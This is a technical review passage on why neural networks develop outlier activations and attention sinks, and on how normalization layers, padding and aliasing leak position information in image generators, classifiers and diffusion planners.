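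*S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing models, concludes from such results that the extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of optimization. For outlier features, the rotation experiments support a narrower conclusion. Rotating a vector preserves its length, and therefore the denominator in RMSNorm. Spreading an outlier of 640 evenly over 4,096 coordinates puts only 10 in each, but the RMS is still about 10, so the layer still shrinks everything else tenfold. In the model with one shared rotation, the large component was still in the stream, spread over all the coordinates. The experiment therefore shows that a model doesn't need the component to be concentrated in a few coordinates, but leaves open whether it needs the component at all, which is the question that matters for outlier-driven rescaling.

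### A trillion tokens without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without outliers appearing. They used the optimizer Muon, which processes each weight matrix's gradient as a whole. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. Muon removes the stretch from the gradient and keeps the rotations, so it treats all coordinates alike.

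Muon alone was not enough to prevent outliers, so Park and colleagues also gave each normalization layer a single learned scale instead of one per coordinate. They still used Adam for the token embedding table, so they added matrices that spread any outliers from that table over all coordinates. The comparison below comes from shorter runs of 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is 0 for a bell curve.

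| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon with one of the two other changes | 66.69 or 703.23 | 11.2 or 12.3 |
| Muon with both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

The full method removed the outliers without making predictions worse. Average accuracy on ten tasks was also nearly the same, at 41.4 percent compared with 41.5 for Adam. When Park and colleagues compressed the two models, each trained on a trillion tokens, to 4 bits, the one without outliers averaged 35.7 percent and the Adam version 26.5.

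The attention sinks remained in the outlier-free model. In models trained with Adam, sink heads mostly gave the other tokens strongly negative scores. The outlier-free model's scores were more balanced, but the sink's score was still far enough above the others to produce a sink, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The survey of attention sinks by Su, Zhang and colleagues cites Park and colleagues' work as evidence that a different training recipe can eliminate both sinks and massive activations, but the analysis in that work supports this only for massive activations.

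### What this means for getting around a limit

The sum-to-one rule is still a good explanation for attention sinks, which remained in the V-scale and outlier-free models. Whatever causes them during training, massive activations in a finished model still turn the first token's vector into a near-constant that attention heads can use.

Pre-norm models trained with Adam usually develop massive activations, which their attention heads then use. The exact coordinates of these activations are a matter of chance, and their size depends heavily on the training settings. Models without these activations still have attention sinks and predict text about equally well, so the claim that networks need massive activations to get around softmax is too strong.

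Whether models need outlier features is less clear. Park and colleagues' model has no extreme coordinates, but a large component spread evenly over all the coordinates of every token would also have an excess kurtosis near 0, and it could still control the denominator in RMSNorm. Ruling this out would require looking for a large, nearly constant direction in the residual stream and removing it, first with the denominator held fixed and then with the denominator allowed to change.

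A network can come to depend on an outlier that began as a by-product of training. An extreme value may first grow because of Adam and the gradients at the first token. If it is present in almost every input, later layers can adapt to it, as they can to a StyleGAN droplet that began as a chance spot. Deleting the value then breaks the attention sinks. This would explain why removing outliers from a finished model can ruin it, while a model trained without them works normally.

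## What happens when outliers are blocked or replaced

Changing the architecture before training is more informative than deleting outliers from a finished model, because the network can then learn a different solution. Researchers have capped large values, removed the normalization that lets one value shrink the others, and given the network a direct way to control the size of its values. If the outliers then shrink, the network may have learned another way to produce the same result, or it may no longer benefit from them.

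Qiu and colleagues tried all these changes in models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values capped at 100 or at 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
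| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

They give one result per design, with no range over repeated runs, so differences of a few thousandths could be chance.

### Capping the values

Clipping replaces any activation above a threshold with the threshold. With a cap of 1,000, the loss spiked often and ended 0.006 higher than without a cap. With a cap of 100 or less, training diverged early.

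The vectors in these models have 2,048 coordinates. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the rest have size 1, RMSNorm reduces the rest to 0.05, and the outlier still dominates. Capping the outlier at 100 leaves the rest at 0.41, and capping it at 10 leaves them at 0.98. In principle, the network could get around the cap by shrinking the other coordinates, because RMSNorm responds only to relative sizes. A value of 100 among values of 0.01 is as dominant as 10,000 among values of 1. Training diverged before the network reached this state.

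Most of the instability seems to come from attention. After Qiu and colleagues added gates to the attention heads, the model trained even with a cap of 10 and lost only 0.003. The gates had already removed most of the massive activations, so the cap mainly affected outlier features.

In the usual implementation of clipping, a value at the cap passes no gradient back, so the earlier layers get no signal to reduce it. The divergence therefore shows that a hard cap works badly when training pushes towards large values. It is weak evidence that the network needs those values, especially since the model that Park and colleagues trained with the Muon optimizer had no outliers and predicted text equally well.

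### Replacing RMSNorm with a pointwise function

Dynamic Tanh applies γ·tanh(αx) + β to each coordinate separately, so an outlier can't shrink the other coordinates. It also removes one possible reason for an outlier to form, which is to preserve information about the vector's length. Small values pass through almost in proportion (with α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, 0.2 becomes 0.10 and 0.4 becomes 0.20), so some of that information gets through without a fixed outlier. Weight demodulation in StyleGAN2 has the same two effects.

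In the 2-billion-parameter model, Dynamic Tanh cut the largest activation to 73 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, or about 29 percent higher perplexity. (The paper reports a gap of 0.259, but these losses differ by 0.252.) Qiu and colleagues conclude that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for stable training and good performance.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no such cost in models with 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

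| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, pre-norm layout | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, attention input normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |

The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043, about fourteen times the 0.0003 that Sun, Canziani and colleagues used. Plain Dynamic Tanh converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate that Qiu and colleagues tried. They therefore compared it with a model trained at more than eight times that rate, and they report no RMSNorm model at 0.0005.

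A low learning rate can itself raise the loss. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, equivalent to about 0.16 in loss. Some of the 0.25 may therefore come from training too slowly. But tolerating a high learning rate is a real advantage of RMSNorm, and a comparison at a single moderate rate can't show it.

Other differences may matter too. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on about 14 tokens per parameter and the smaller ones on 60, so a gap might have appeared in the larger models with longer training. Zhu and LeCun, who co-wrote the 7-billion-parameter study, also helped develop Dynamic Tanh and may have known better how to set it up. I expect an RMSNorm run at 0.0005 would settle more of this than further argument about what outliers do.

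Adding gates narrows the gap in loss between the Dynamic Tanh and RMSNorm models. With gated attention, the Dynamic Tanh model trained stably even at a learning rate of 0.0043, and it reached a loss of 2.041 at its best rate, 0.002. A second gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer lowered the loss to 1.969, only 0.018 higher than that of the RMSNorm model with gates in the same places. This fits the view that the network had lacked a way to control the size of its activations, although the higher learning rate may account for part of the improvement.

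### Sinks that form by another route

In the 7-billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh, the largest activation fell by 96 percent, but attention sinks became more common. Massive activations help sinks form when normalization turns a vector with extreme coordinates into a sparse, nearly constant one, which Dynamic Tanh can't do. The heads still used the first token as their reference point, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute to unspecified "alternative strategies".

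Sandwich normalization had a similar result. It adds a second normalization at the end of each block:

new x = x + Norm(F(Norm(x)))

In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, the second normalization limits each coordinate of a block's output to 64 times its learned scale. This makes it hard for a block to write a value in the thousands in one step. With this normalization, the largest activation fell to 520, the share of heads with a sink barely changed, and perplexity improved slightly.

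Normalizing the attention input only for queries and keys reduced the largest activation further, to 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that massive activations mainly serve to influence queries and keys. Another possible reason for the drop is that the value vectors in this variant come from the unnormalized stream, so an extreme coordinate could also lengthen the sink's value vector. That vector has to stay short for the head to output almost nothing.

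Replacing the feed-forward blocks, where massive activations usually arise, didn't prevent attention sinks either. When a single linear layer replaced each block, the largest activation was 688 and 58.9 percent of heads had a sink. When extra attention layers replaced the blocks, the largest activation was 637 and 73.9 percent of heads had a sink. The large values built up gradually over many layers instead of appearing in one step. Both models were worse at predicting text, with perplexities of 12.5 and 10.8 respectively.

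*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports a strong attention sink in a model whose token vectors stay much shorter than usual. All these changes keep softmax, so each head's attention weights must still sum to one.

### Moving outliers into parameters

PreAffine, a change that Qiu and colleagues introduced, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm:

output = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x)

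Here λ₁ is a list of learned numbers, one per coordinate, shared by all tokens. Outlier features occupy the same coordinates on most tokens, so λ₁ can enlarge those coordinates just before the division. In one model, λ₁ reached 7.19 at coordinate 1326, so a value of 100 in the stream counted as 719 in the denominator. The ordinary learned scale, applied after the division, was only 0.06 at that coordinate, which shrank it again.

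The outlier thus moved from the residual stream into the parameters, and the rescaling continued. In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, the largest activation in the stream fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss fell by 0.003. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, the outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then quickly shrank. Qiu and colleagues suggest that λ₁ was too small at first to do the rescaling, so the network relied on large activations until λ₁ had grown.

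The relocated outliers also made the model harder to compress. When Qiu and colleagues stored the larger model's weights and activations in 4 bits, the PreAffine version lost 2.8 points of average accuracy, while the version with gated attention alone lost 1.5. The PreAffine version's residual stream looked smoother, but large values still appeared inside the normalization layer.

### A gate after normalization

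GatedNorm gives the network a direct way to control the size of the normalized vector. If y is the output of RMSNorm, the layer computes

gate = σ(W_up · swish(W_down · y)), output = gate ⊙ y

Swish is another name for SiLU, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose output lies between 0 and 1. W_down compresses the vector to as few as 16 numbers, and W_up expands it again, so the gate adds few parameters. Each coordinate gets its own factor, which depends on the token.

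Gated attention reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800, and adding GatedNorm reduced it to 430. Together they lowered the loss from 1.964 to 1.951. The 24.6-billion-parameter model had no early surge of outliers. The learned scale furthest from 1 was 0.73, whereas without GatedNorm one had fallen to 0.004. The network no longer had a large coordinate to scale down, so the outliers seem to have shrunk here because they were no longer useful. Some may remain, since a value of 430 would still dominate a vector whose other coordinates are near 1.

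GatedNorm helps identify what networks used outliers for. Its gate receives y after RMSNorm has removed the length of the input x, so doubling x changes neither y nor the gate. GatedNorm therefore can't recover the length and can only set the output's size according to the vector's direction. If that is enough to make outliers shrink, they were probably useful mainly for controlling the output's size, and less for preserving information about the input's length.

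With GatedNorm, the larger model's average accuracy on eleven tests rose from 52.7 to 54.8 percent, though more than a third of the gain came from a single mathematics test. The improvement may not come from removing outliers. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that multiplies the whole vector by one number, which is closer to what an outlier does. This gate reduced outliers about as much as GatedNorm did, but the model performed only about as well as one without GatedNorm. The extra benefit seems to come from adjusting each coordinate separately, which an outlier can't do.

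A similar test supports their account of why SiLU, a common activation function, works well. Replacing it with a sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks, which limits how large their outputs become, cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In models with gated attention, however, the loss was 0.002 lower with the sigmoid than with SiLU. SiLU's usual advantage may therefore lie partly in how easily it produces outliers.

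### Which gates remove attention sinks

Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's vector h:

output = σ(W_g · h) ⊙ (ordinary attention output)

When nothing is relevant to an attention head, it can now output almost zero whatever its attention weights are. In the Qwen team's first paper on the method, from 2025, attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the average largest activation also fell, from about 1,053 to 94.

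Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied what the gate depends on and how many heads share it.

| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current vector, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector, one gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed after training, per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
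| Fixed after training, per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Position in the text | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's starting vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B shows why most of these gates fail. It should act only when the previous token is an apostrophe. A fixed gate weakens the head equally everywhere, and a gate based on position has no information about the words. A gate that uses the token's starting vector can identify the current token but not the previous one. The token's vector at a later layer can contain that information because earlier attention blocks have added it.

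A single gate shared by all heads receives the right input but can't turn one head off while leaving another on. It nearly eliminates massive activations but leaves many attention sinks. In the Qwen team's own models, a shared gate also reduced massive activations but left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the gate shrinks everything equally. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they measured how much the gate preserved different patterns of variation across tokens, after correcting for overall size. It preserved 74 percent for the patterns that matched the sink most closely and 94.5 percent for those that matched it least. When they replaced each token's gates with their average, the figures were 95.7 and 99.0 percent, so the selective effect depends on having separate gates for separate channels.

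These results are the clearest case of a network dropping a behaviour because it has a better way to do the same thing. The gate leaves softmax unchanged, so a head could still use a sink. But the gate also weakens the gradients that flow back to the first token, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the fall in massive activations comes from the forward pass.

Gates don't always remove outliers completely. In hybrid models, Su, Sun and colleagues found that gates on the full-attention layers greatly reduced massive activations, but a small peak remained before each of these layers throughout training. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates, show the same peaks. Outlier features also remain in Qwen3-Next, as they do in models that use only linear attention. Gated attention replaces a function of softmax, so there is no strong reason to expect it to remove outliers that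 act through RMSNorm.

### A learned term in the softmax denominator

OpenAI's GPT-OSS takes a smaller step. Each head has one learned number b, which adds a term to the denominator:

weightᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(b) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. The extra term works like a sink token with a value vector of zero, but it takes up no position in the text. Register tokens in image models are a related idea. The extra term also makes the weights depend on the overall level of the scores, which ordinary softmax ignores. With b = 0, the weights on three real tokens sum to 75 percent if each score is 0 and to 0.04 percent if each score is −9.

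This seems to conflict with the finding that fixed gates fail, because b is the same for every text. The proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* that such a term acts as a gate resolves the conflict, because the gate is

σ(L − b), where L = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

L is high when at least one token matches well. Only the threshold b is fixed, while the gate itself depends on the text.

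GPT-OSS uses a learned term to absorb attention. It has no massive activations, and its real tokens don't act as attention sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the same kind of term. The term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token stayed the main sink in others. Perplexity didn't improve consistently, and the final design left the term out.

A fixed threshold may be part of the problem. L grows with the number of tokens, so a value of b that keeps a head's output small in a short text can be too low in a long one. A real sink token's score depends on the query, so a head can adjust it. This is only a possible explanation, and it doesn't account for the cleaner result in GPT-OSS.

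### Use in released models

By late 2026, gated attention had become common in models with published designs. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it for Tencent's Hy4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini and an 816-billion-parameter model from Meta, among others. The entry for the original Inkling, released in July, doesn't mention a gate.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has gates on 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a form of linear attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, kept the gates but changed those 24 layers to sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

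Learned sink terms are less common in the gallery. The gallery lists them for a coding model that the company Recursive released in October. The entries for Mistral's trillion-parameter model and MiniMax M3 mention neither method, but the gallery's entries are short and can leave out methods that a model uses. For example, DeepSeek-V4 has learned sink terms that its entry doesn't list.

Several recent models use sandwich normalization, including one from Liquid AI that combines it with gated attention. Neither GatedNorm nor Dynamic Tanh appears in the gallery's 2026 entries.

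Developers may have adopted gates for reasons unrelated to outliers. In the Qwen team's tests, a gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, while the ungated one scored 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that this evidence comes from a model with 15 billion parameters in which every token can attend to all earlier ones. Many of the newer models are far larger, attend to only some earlier tokens, and accept texts of a million tokens.

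## Information passing between positions and examples meant to be separate

Language models normalize each token separately, but image networks and robot planners often share a mean and standard deviation across many positions or training examples. These shared statistics let information pass between positions or examples that the designer meant to keep separate. Networks can also get information about location from simpler sources, such as the zeros used to pad the edges of an image.

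### What convolution excludes

A convolutional layer slides one small filter over an image or a sequence and computes a weighted sum at every position. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) defines the two limits this creates. A network is translation equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. It is local if the output at each position depends only on the input within a surrounding neighbourhood, called the receptive field. Each layer with filters of width k extends this field by (k − 1)/2 positions on each side.

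A network with both properties must produce the same output for any two positions with identical neighbourhoods, so it can't determine where in the image a position lies. This helps a classifier learn to recognize cups anywhere in an image from photographs that show them in only a few places.

Training examples should also be kept separate from each other. The prediction for one photograph shouldn't depend on the others in its batch, because a trained network often has to classify each photograph alone.

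### Zeros at the edge

Near the border of an image, a filter extends past the last pixel, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels, applied to a row of ones, therefore outputs 1 in the interior and 2/3 at each end. Later layers can detect the lower values and pass information about the border inward, a little further with each layer.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two trained image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a one-layer readout on their activations. The readout had to produce the same map for every picture, with values rising steadily from one side to the other. Its output correlated with the correct map at 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but at only 0.01 when the readout worked directly from the pixels. It also succeeded on entirely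 black images, where the border is the only clue to position. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 in the first group of layers to 0.66 in the fifth, as one would expect if position information spreads inward from the edges.

Removing the zero padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This also disturbs a network trained with padding, so Islam and colleagues trained other networks without it from the start. On a task that involves labeling every pixel, the score was 23.1 with padding and 12.3 without. This comparison is also imperfect, because feature maps shrink at every layer without padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, found that position information helps with some tasks and hurts with others.

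Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a single convolutional layer can be enough to detect where a patch is in an image. Their network had one 5×5 filter, followed by a step that keeps only the largest response in the image and discards its location. It learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner. A filter can do this by shifting the image. Suppose its only non-zero weight copies the pixel two rows down and two columns to the right. A bright pixel in the top-left corner then moves outside the output, so the largest response is 0, while one in the bottom-right corner stays inside and gives a largest response of 1.

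Deeper networks can use the border from much further away. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in opposite corners of a black square, then surrounded the square with wider and wider black frames. The classifier ResNet-18 could still tell which corner a photograph was in when the frame was 128 pixels wide. In a standard 224×224 input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so this network can in principle locate objects anywhere in the picture.

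Their remedy, full convolution, enlarges the output map to include every position where the filter overlaps the input, even partly. It improved results on small datasets, but it hides an object's position only when the background is black. Applied to a row of ones, a filter of three ones gives 1, 2, 3, …, 3, 2, 1, and the lower values at the ends reveal the edges. The edges of an ordinary photograph can still be detected in the same way.

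Some networks depend on the image border. Kamb and Ganguli trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits with circular padding, which joins opposite edges so that the image has no border. The generated images looked more like textures and less like separate digits.

### Detail that sticks to the pixel grid

StyleGAN2, the image generator that replaced instance normalization with weight demodulation, still leaked position information. When a user gradually changed the latent code to turn a face, hair and skin texture tended to stay at the same pixels while the head moved. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) found three sources of position information: image borders, the random noise added at each pixel, and aliasing.

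A pixel grid can represent patterns only down to a certain fineness. Anything finer shows up as a false, coarser pattern that depends on the grid, which is why a striped shirt can shimmer on video. This is called aliasing, and in a generator it comes from enlargement and from the activation function. The simplest way to enlarge a 4×4 map to 8×8 is to copy each pixel, which lets later layers distinguish odd columns from even ones. The same happens at each doubling, and together these distinctions identify the exact column, like the binary digits of a number. Smoother methods leave fainter traces, but training can still amplify them. Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, cause aliasing by creating corners that are too sharp for the grid.

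StyleGAN3, the redesigned generator, treats each feature map as a grid of samples from a smooth, continuous signal. It enlarges the map before each activation function, and afterwards filters out detail too fine for the grid and shrinks the map again. It also computes a 10-pixel margin around the visible picture, so the map's border lies outside it.

The table shows each step of the redesign for 256×256 faces. Karras and colleagues measured the translation score by shifting the generator's starting map and checking whether the picture shifted by the same amount. A score of 16 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 16 percent of the brightness range, and 63 decibels to less than 0.1 percent. A lower FID means better image quality.

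| Design, with each row adding to the one above | Translation score (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with a starting map that can shift | 16.2 | 4.79 |
| No noise inputs | 15.8 | 4.54 |
| Simpler generator | 19.5 | 5.21 |
| Margin and better enlargement | 24.6 | 6.02 |
| Filtering around activation functions | 30.6 | 6.35 |
| Stricter removal of fine detail | 43.9 | 4.78 |
| Starting map moves with the latent code | 45.2 | 4.64 |
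| Separate filter settings for each layer | 63.0 | 4.62 |

Removing the noise inputs made no difference at first, presumably because the network could still get position from aliasing and the borders. Adding the noise back to the finished design reduced the score from 63.0 to 24.5. Anyone who tested the noise only in the original generator would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

With ideal filters and an unlimited canvas, every layer of StyleGAN3 would be exactly equivariant, even to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Real filters only approximate this, but the visible sticking disappeared. A second version is also equivariant to rotation. Training on 1024×1024 faces took 1,106 GPU hours for StyleGAN2, 1,576 for the first version of StyleGAN3 (42 percent more), and 2,248 for the rotation version (about twice as many as StyleGAN2). Image quality stayed about the same, with FIDs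 of 3.79, 3.67 and 3.66 respectively.

The guarantee covers only the generator's layers. The discriminator still has access to pixel positions, and Karras and colleagues suspect this is why teeth don't move correctly when a head turns. The design also conflicts with training images whose jagged edges follow the pixel grid, such as retro game graphics. The generator itself still carried position information, since some of its feature maps formed coordinate systems that moved with the surfaces in the picture. This lets it attach details to a moving face.

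StyleGAN3 also avoids leaking information through normalization. It divides its feature maps by a running average from training, so nothing in the current image can change the divisor.

### Stripes in the weights of image classifiers

Many image classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions and discards where a feature appeared. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) plotted each filter's weights by position in the last convolutional layer of such networks. They saw an odd pattern of horizontal stripes, with weights that varied from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right.

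One proposed explanation is that the stripes preserve information about vertical position before pooling erases it. For example, a filter could respond to sky in its top row and grass in its bottom row. After averaging, its response would still show that sky appeared above grass, but not where in the picture. Such a filter is consistent with convolution because it encodes relative position within its own window.

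Several experiments link the stripes to pooling and to the layout of photographs. When Petrov and colleagues rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed the pooling from a simple network, the stripes disappeared, although the final layer then needed 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted. Both changes had the same effects in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 kept its stripes without pooling.

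Another variant averaged each row separately, which keeps vertical position. The stripes vanished from the last convolutional layer but remained clear in the one before it, which surprised the researchers and doesn't fit their explanation well. They didn't remove the stripes from a trained network or test whether its decisions use vertical position, so their explanation of the stripes' purpose remains a hypothesis.

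### Finding the middle of a noise sequence

Pfrommer and colleagues designed a task in which a network receives a sequence of 600 independent random numbers. At every position, the network must output that position's place in the sequence, on a scale that rises evenly from −0.5 at the left end to 0.5 at the right. The numbers contain no information about position, so the only clue is the zero padding at the two ends.

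The network had 32 convolutional layers with filters of width 5, so its filters together reached 64 positions in each direction. For the 472 positions in the middle, they covered only noise. Without normalization, the network located positions near the ends and output 0 everywhere else, the best constant guess. With instance normalization, the average output rose steadily across the whole sequence, although the outputs for individual sequences were noisy.

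The two networks differed only in their normalization layers, and the convolutions couldn't reach the middle. The information must therefore have travelled through the means and standard deviations.

Pfrommer and colleagues also trained a small readout on each layer. Without normalization, position information moved inward at a constant speed, as expected from the growing reach of the filters. With normalization, it moved faster in the deeper layers and covered the whole sequence by the last few layers. Their criterion for success was fairly lenient, because the average output at a position only had to differ measurably from the average at every other position, and they used 3.2 million predictions, enough to detect tiny differences. The steadily rising average is better evidence that the network solved the task.

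### How a shared mean can reach one position

It isn't obvious how this could work, because instance normalization subtracts the same mean and divides by the same standard deviation at all 600 positions. A signal from the left end therefore affects every position equally, which doesn't help any of them determine its own location.

Pfrommer and colleagues propose that the network uses the noise to direct the signal. Nearby positions have access to some of the same random numbers because their receptive fields overlap, but distant positions share none.

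For example, suppose the network computes a sign, +1 or −1, from each short stretch of noise. One position near the left end, which the network can identify by the padding, adds 6 times the sign of the stretch 20 places to its right. This moves the mean of the 600 values up or down by 0.01, depending on the sign, and normalization then shifts every position by about the same amount in the opposite direction. Each position then multiplies this shift by the sign of the stretch 20 places to its *left*. For the position 40 places to the right of the sender, both signs come from the same stretch, so they multiply to 1 and the result is always about −0.01. For all other positions, the signs are unrelated and the result averages zero.

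The signal went to every position but is consistent at only one. Later layers at that position can treat this as evidence that it is 40 places from the sender, and the position can send a signal of its own. Pfrommer and colleagues call this multi-hop message passing.

The signal in this example is weak. If the ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 600 of them varies by about 0.04 by chance, four times the size of the signal. A real network could reduce this noise by combining 64 channels and many senders, but some would remain, as it did in the trained network's outputs. The mechanism also works only if the sequence contains noise or some other distinctive pattern, because all stretches of a constant sequence look alike and the signal can't single out any position.

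Even at the last layer, one exchange could carry information no further than position 192, because the receptive fields of positions 64 and 192 just touch. The middle of the sequence is 300 positions from each end, so if the proposed mechanism is right, the network must have used it several times in a row.

### Two sequences joined by one layer

To test the idea, Pfrommer and colleagues ran two noise sequences of 129 numbers through two copies of a network with shared weights. The only connection between the copies was a normalization layer that computed its statistics over both sequences together. The end of the first sequence was identical to the start of the second. The network had to output −1 for the first sequence and +1 for the second.

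Without any overlap, the task is impossible because swapping the two sequences would swap the two outputs. The network can do no better than output 0 for both, which gives an error of 1. As the overlap increased, the error stayed near 1 until about half of each sequence was shared, and then dropped almost to zero.

This shows that shared noise and shared statistics are enough for communication. It also suggests that each exchange covers less distance than the theoretical maximum. Two receptive fields of 129 positions overlap by half when their centres are about 64 positions apart, so a signal probably needs more steps to reach the middle than that maximum implies. However, this test used only a tenth as much training as the main experiment, and a longer run might have succeeded with less overlap.

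The test doesn't establish that the 600-position network works the same way. A more direct check would be to look for channels in that network whose mean follows the noise near the ends, hold those means constant, and see whether the middle positions lose information about their location.

Results with other normalization layers fit the proposal. Networks with group normalization located positions further from the ends when the layer had more groups. Each group adds another mean and standard deviation that can carry a signal.

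Batch normalization worked too, with four sequences of 250 numbers in each batch, even though signals from the four sequences interfere with one another. When Pfrommer and colleagues replaced the batch statistics with fixed averages from training, the network could no longer locate the middle positions. This was inevitable, because fixed averages turn the layer into a constant rescaling, and a network without normalization provably can't locate those positions.

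The finding may help explain why networks trained with batch normalization on small batches often perform worse when they switch to fixed averages after training. The usual explanation is that statistics from a small batch differ from the long-run averages. Pfrommer and colleagues add that the switch may also cut off a route the network had learned to use for passing information between examples. They showed this only in their artificial task, so its importance in ordinary image networks is unknown.

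### Planners that rely on locality

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the robot planner that Pfrommer and colleagues use as their example. Diffuser is a diffusion model that turns noise into a sequence of states and actions. At each denoising step, small filters make neighbouring moments of the plan consistent with each other, and over many steps the whole plan becomes coherent. After training only on straight routes, Diffuser could produce V-shaped ones by joining two straight pieces.

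Diffuser also uses group normalization, which computes its statistics over the entire plan. Because the input is noisy, it contains the distinctive patterns that the proposed mechanism requires. Pfrommer and colleagues conclude that group normalization makes the planner less able to combine pieces of different routes.

According to Kamb and Ganguli's theory, a diffusion model that fits its training objective perfectly can only reproduce its training examples. In their small image models, locality and equivariance prevented this perfect fit, so different parts of a picture could follow different training images. This suggests that a leak between distant parts of a plan could let a planner fit complete training routes more closely, making it less able to combine parts of different routes in new ways.

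None of these studies measured that harm in a planner. Pfrommer and colleagues tested group normalization in their small network, not in Diffuser, and Diffuser joined routes even with the layer in place. Its design also lets distant parts of a plan influence each other, but only over many steps. Researchers could measure the harm from the leak by training a version of Diffuser that normalizes each moment separately and comparing how often it and the original find new combinations.

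Later planners enforce the separation in other ways. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes a model that trains only on short segments and joins segments when it generates a plan. It can't learn patterns longer than the training segments, whatever its normalization layers do.

Too much independence also causes problems. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proved that the usual ways of joining local predictions generally don't correspond to any valid probability distribution over whole plans. It added a correction for how neighbouring segments affect each other and achieved the best results so far on several route-joining tasks.

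### Batches that contain the answer

Batch normalization does little harm when the examples in each batch are chosen at random. But if the examples are related, the network can use their shared statistics to help predict the right answer.

In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) trained a classifier with batch normalization on batches of 32 photographs that always contained exactly two from each of 16 classes. The classifier did well on new batches with the same composition but badly on random batches and when fixed averages replaced the batch statistics. It had learned to use the fact that every photograph shared its batch with another of the same class. Normalizing over 16 photographs from different classes removed this information.

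The same problem also arises unintentionally. Mask R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs, examines many candidate regions of each photograph in its final stage. Wu and Johnson measured a detection score of 30.7 when each processor normalized the regions of one photograph together. Mixing the regions among processors before normalization raised the score to 41.7.

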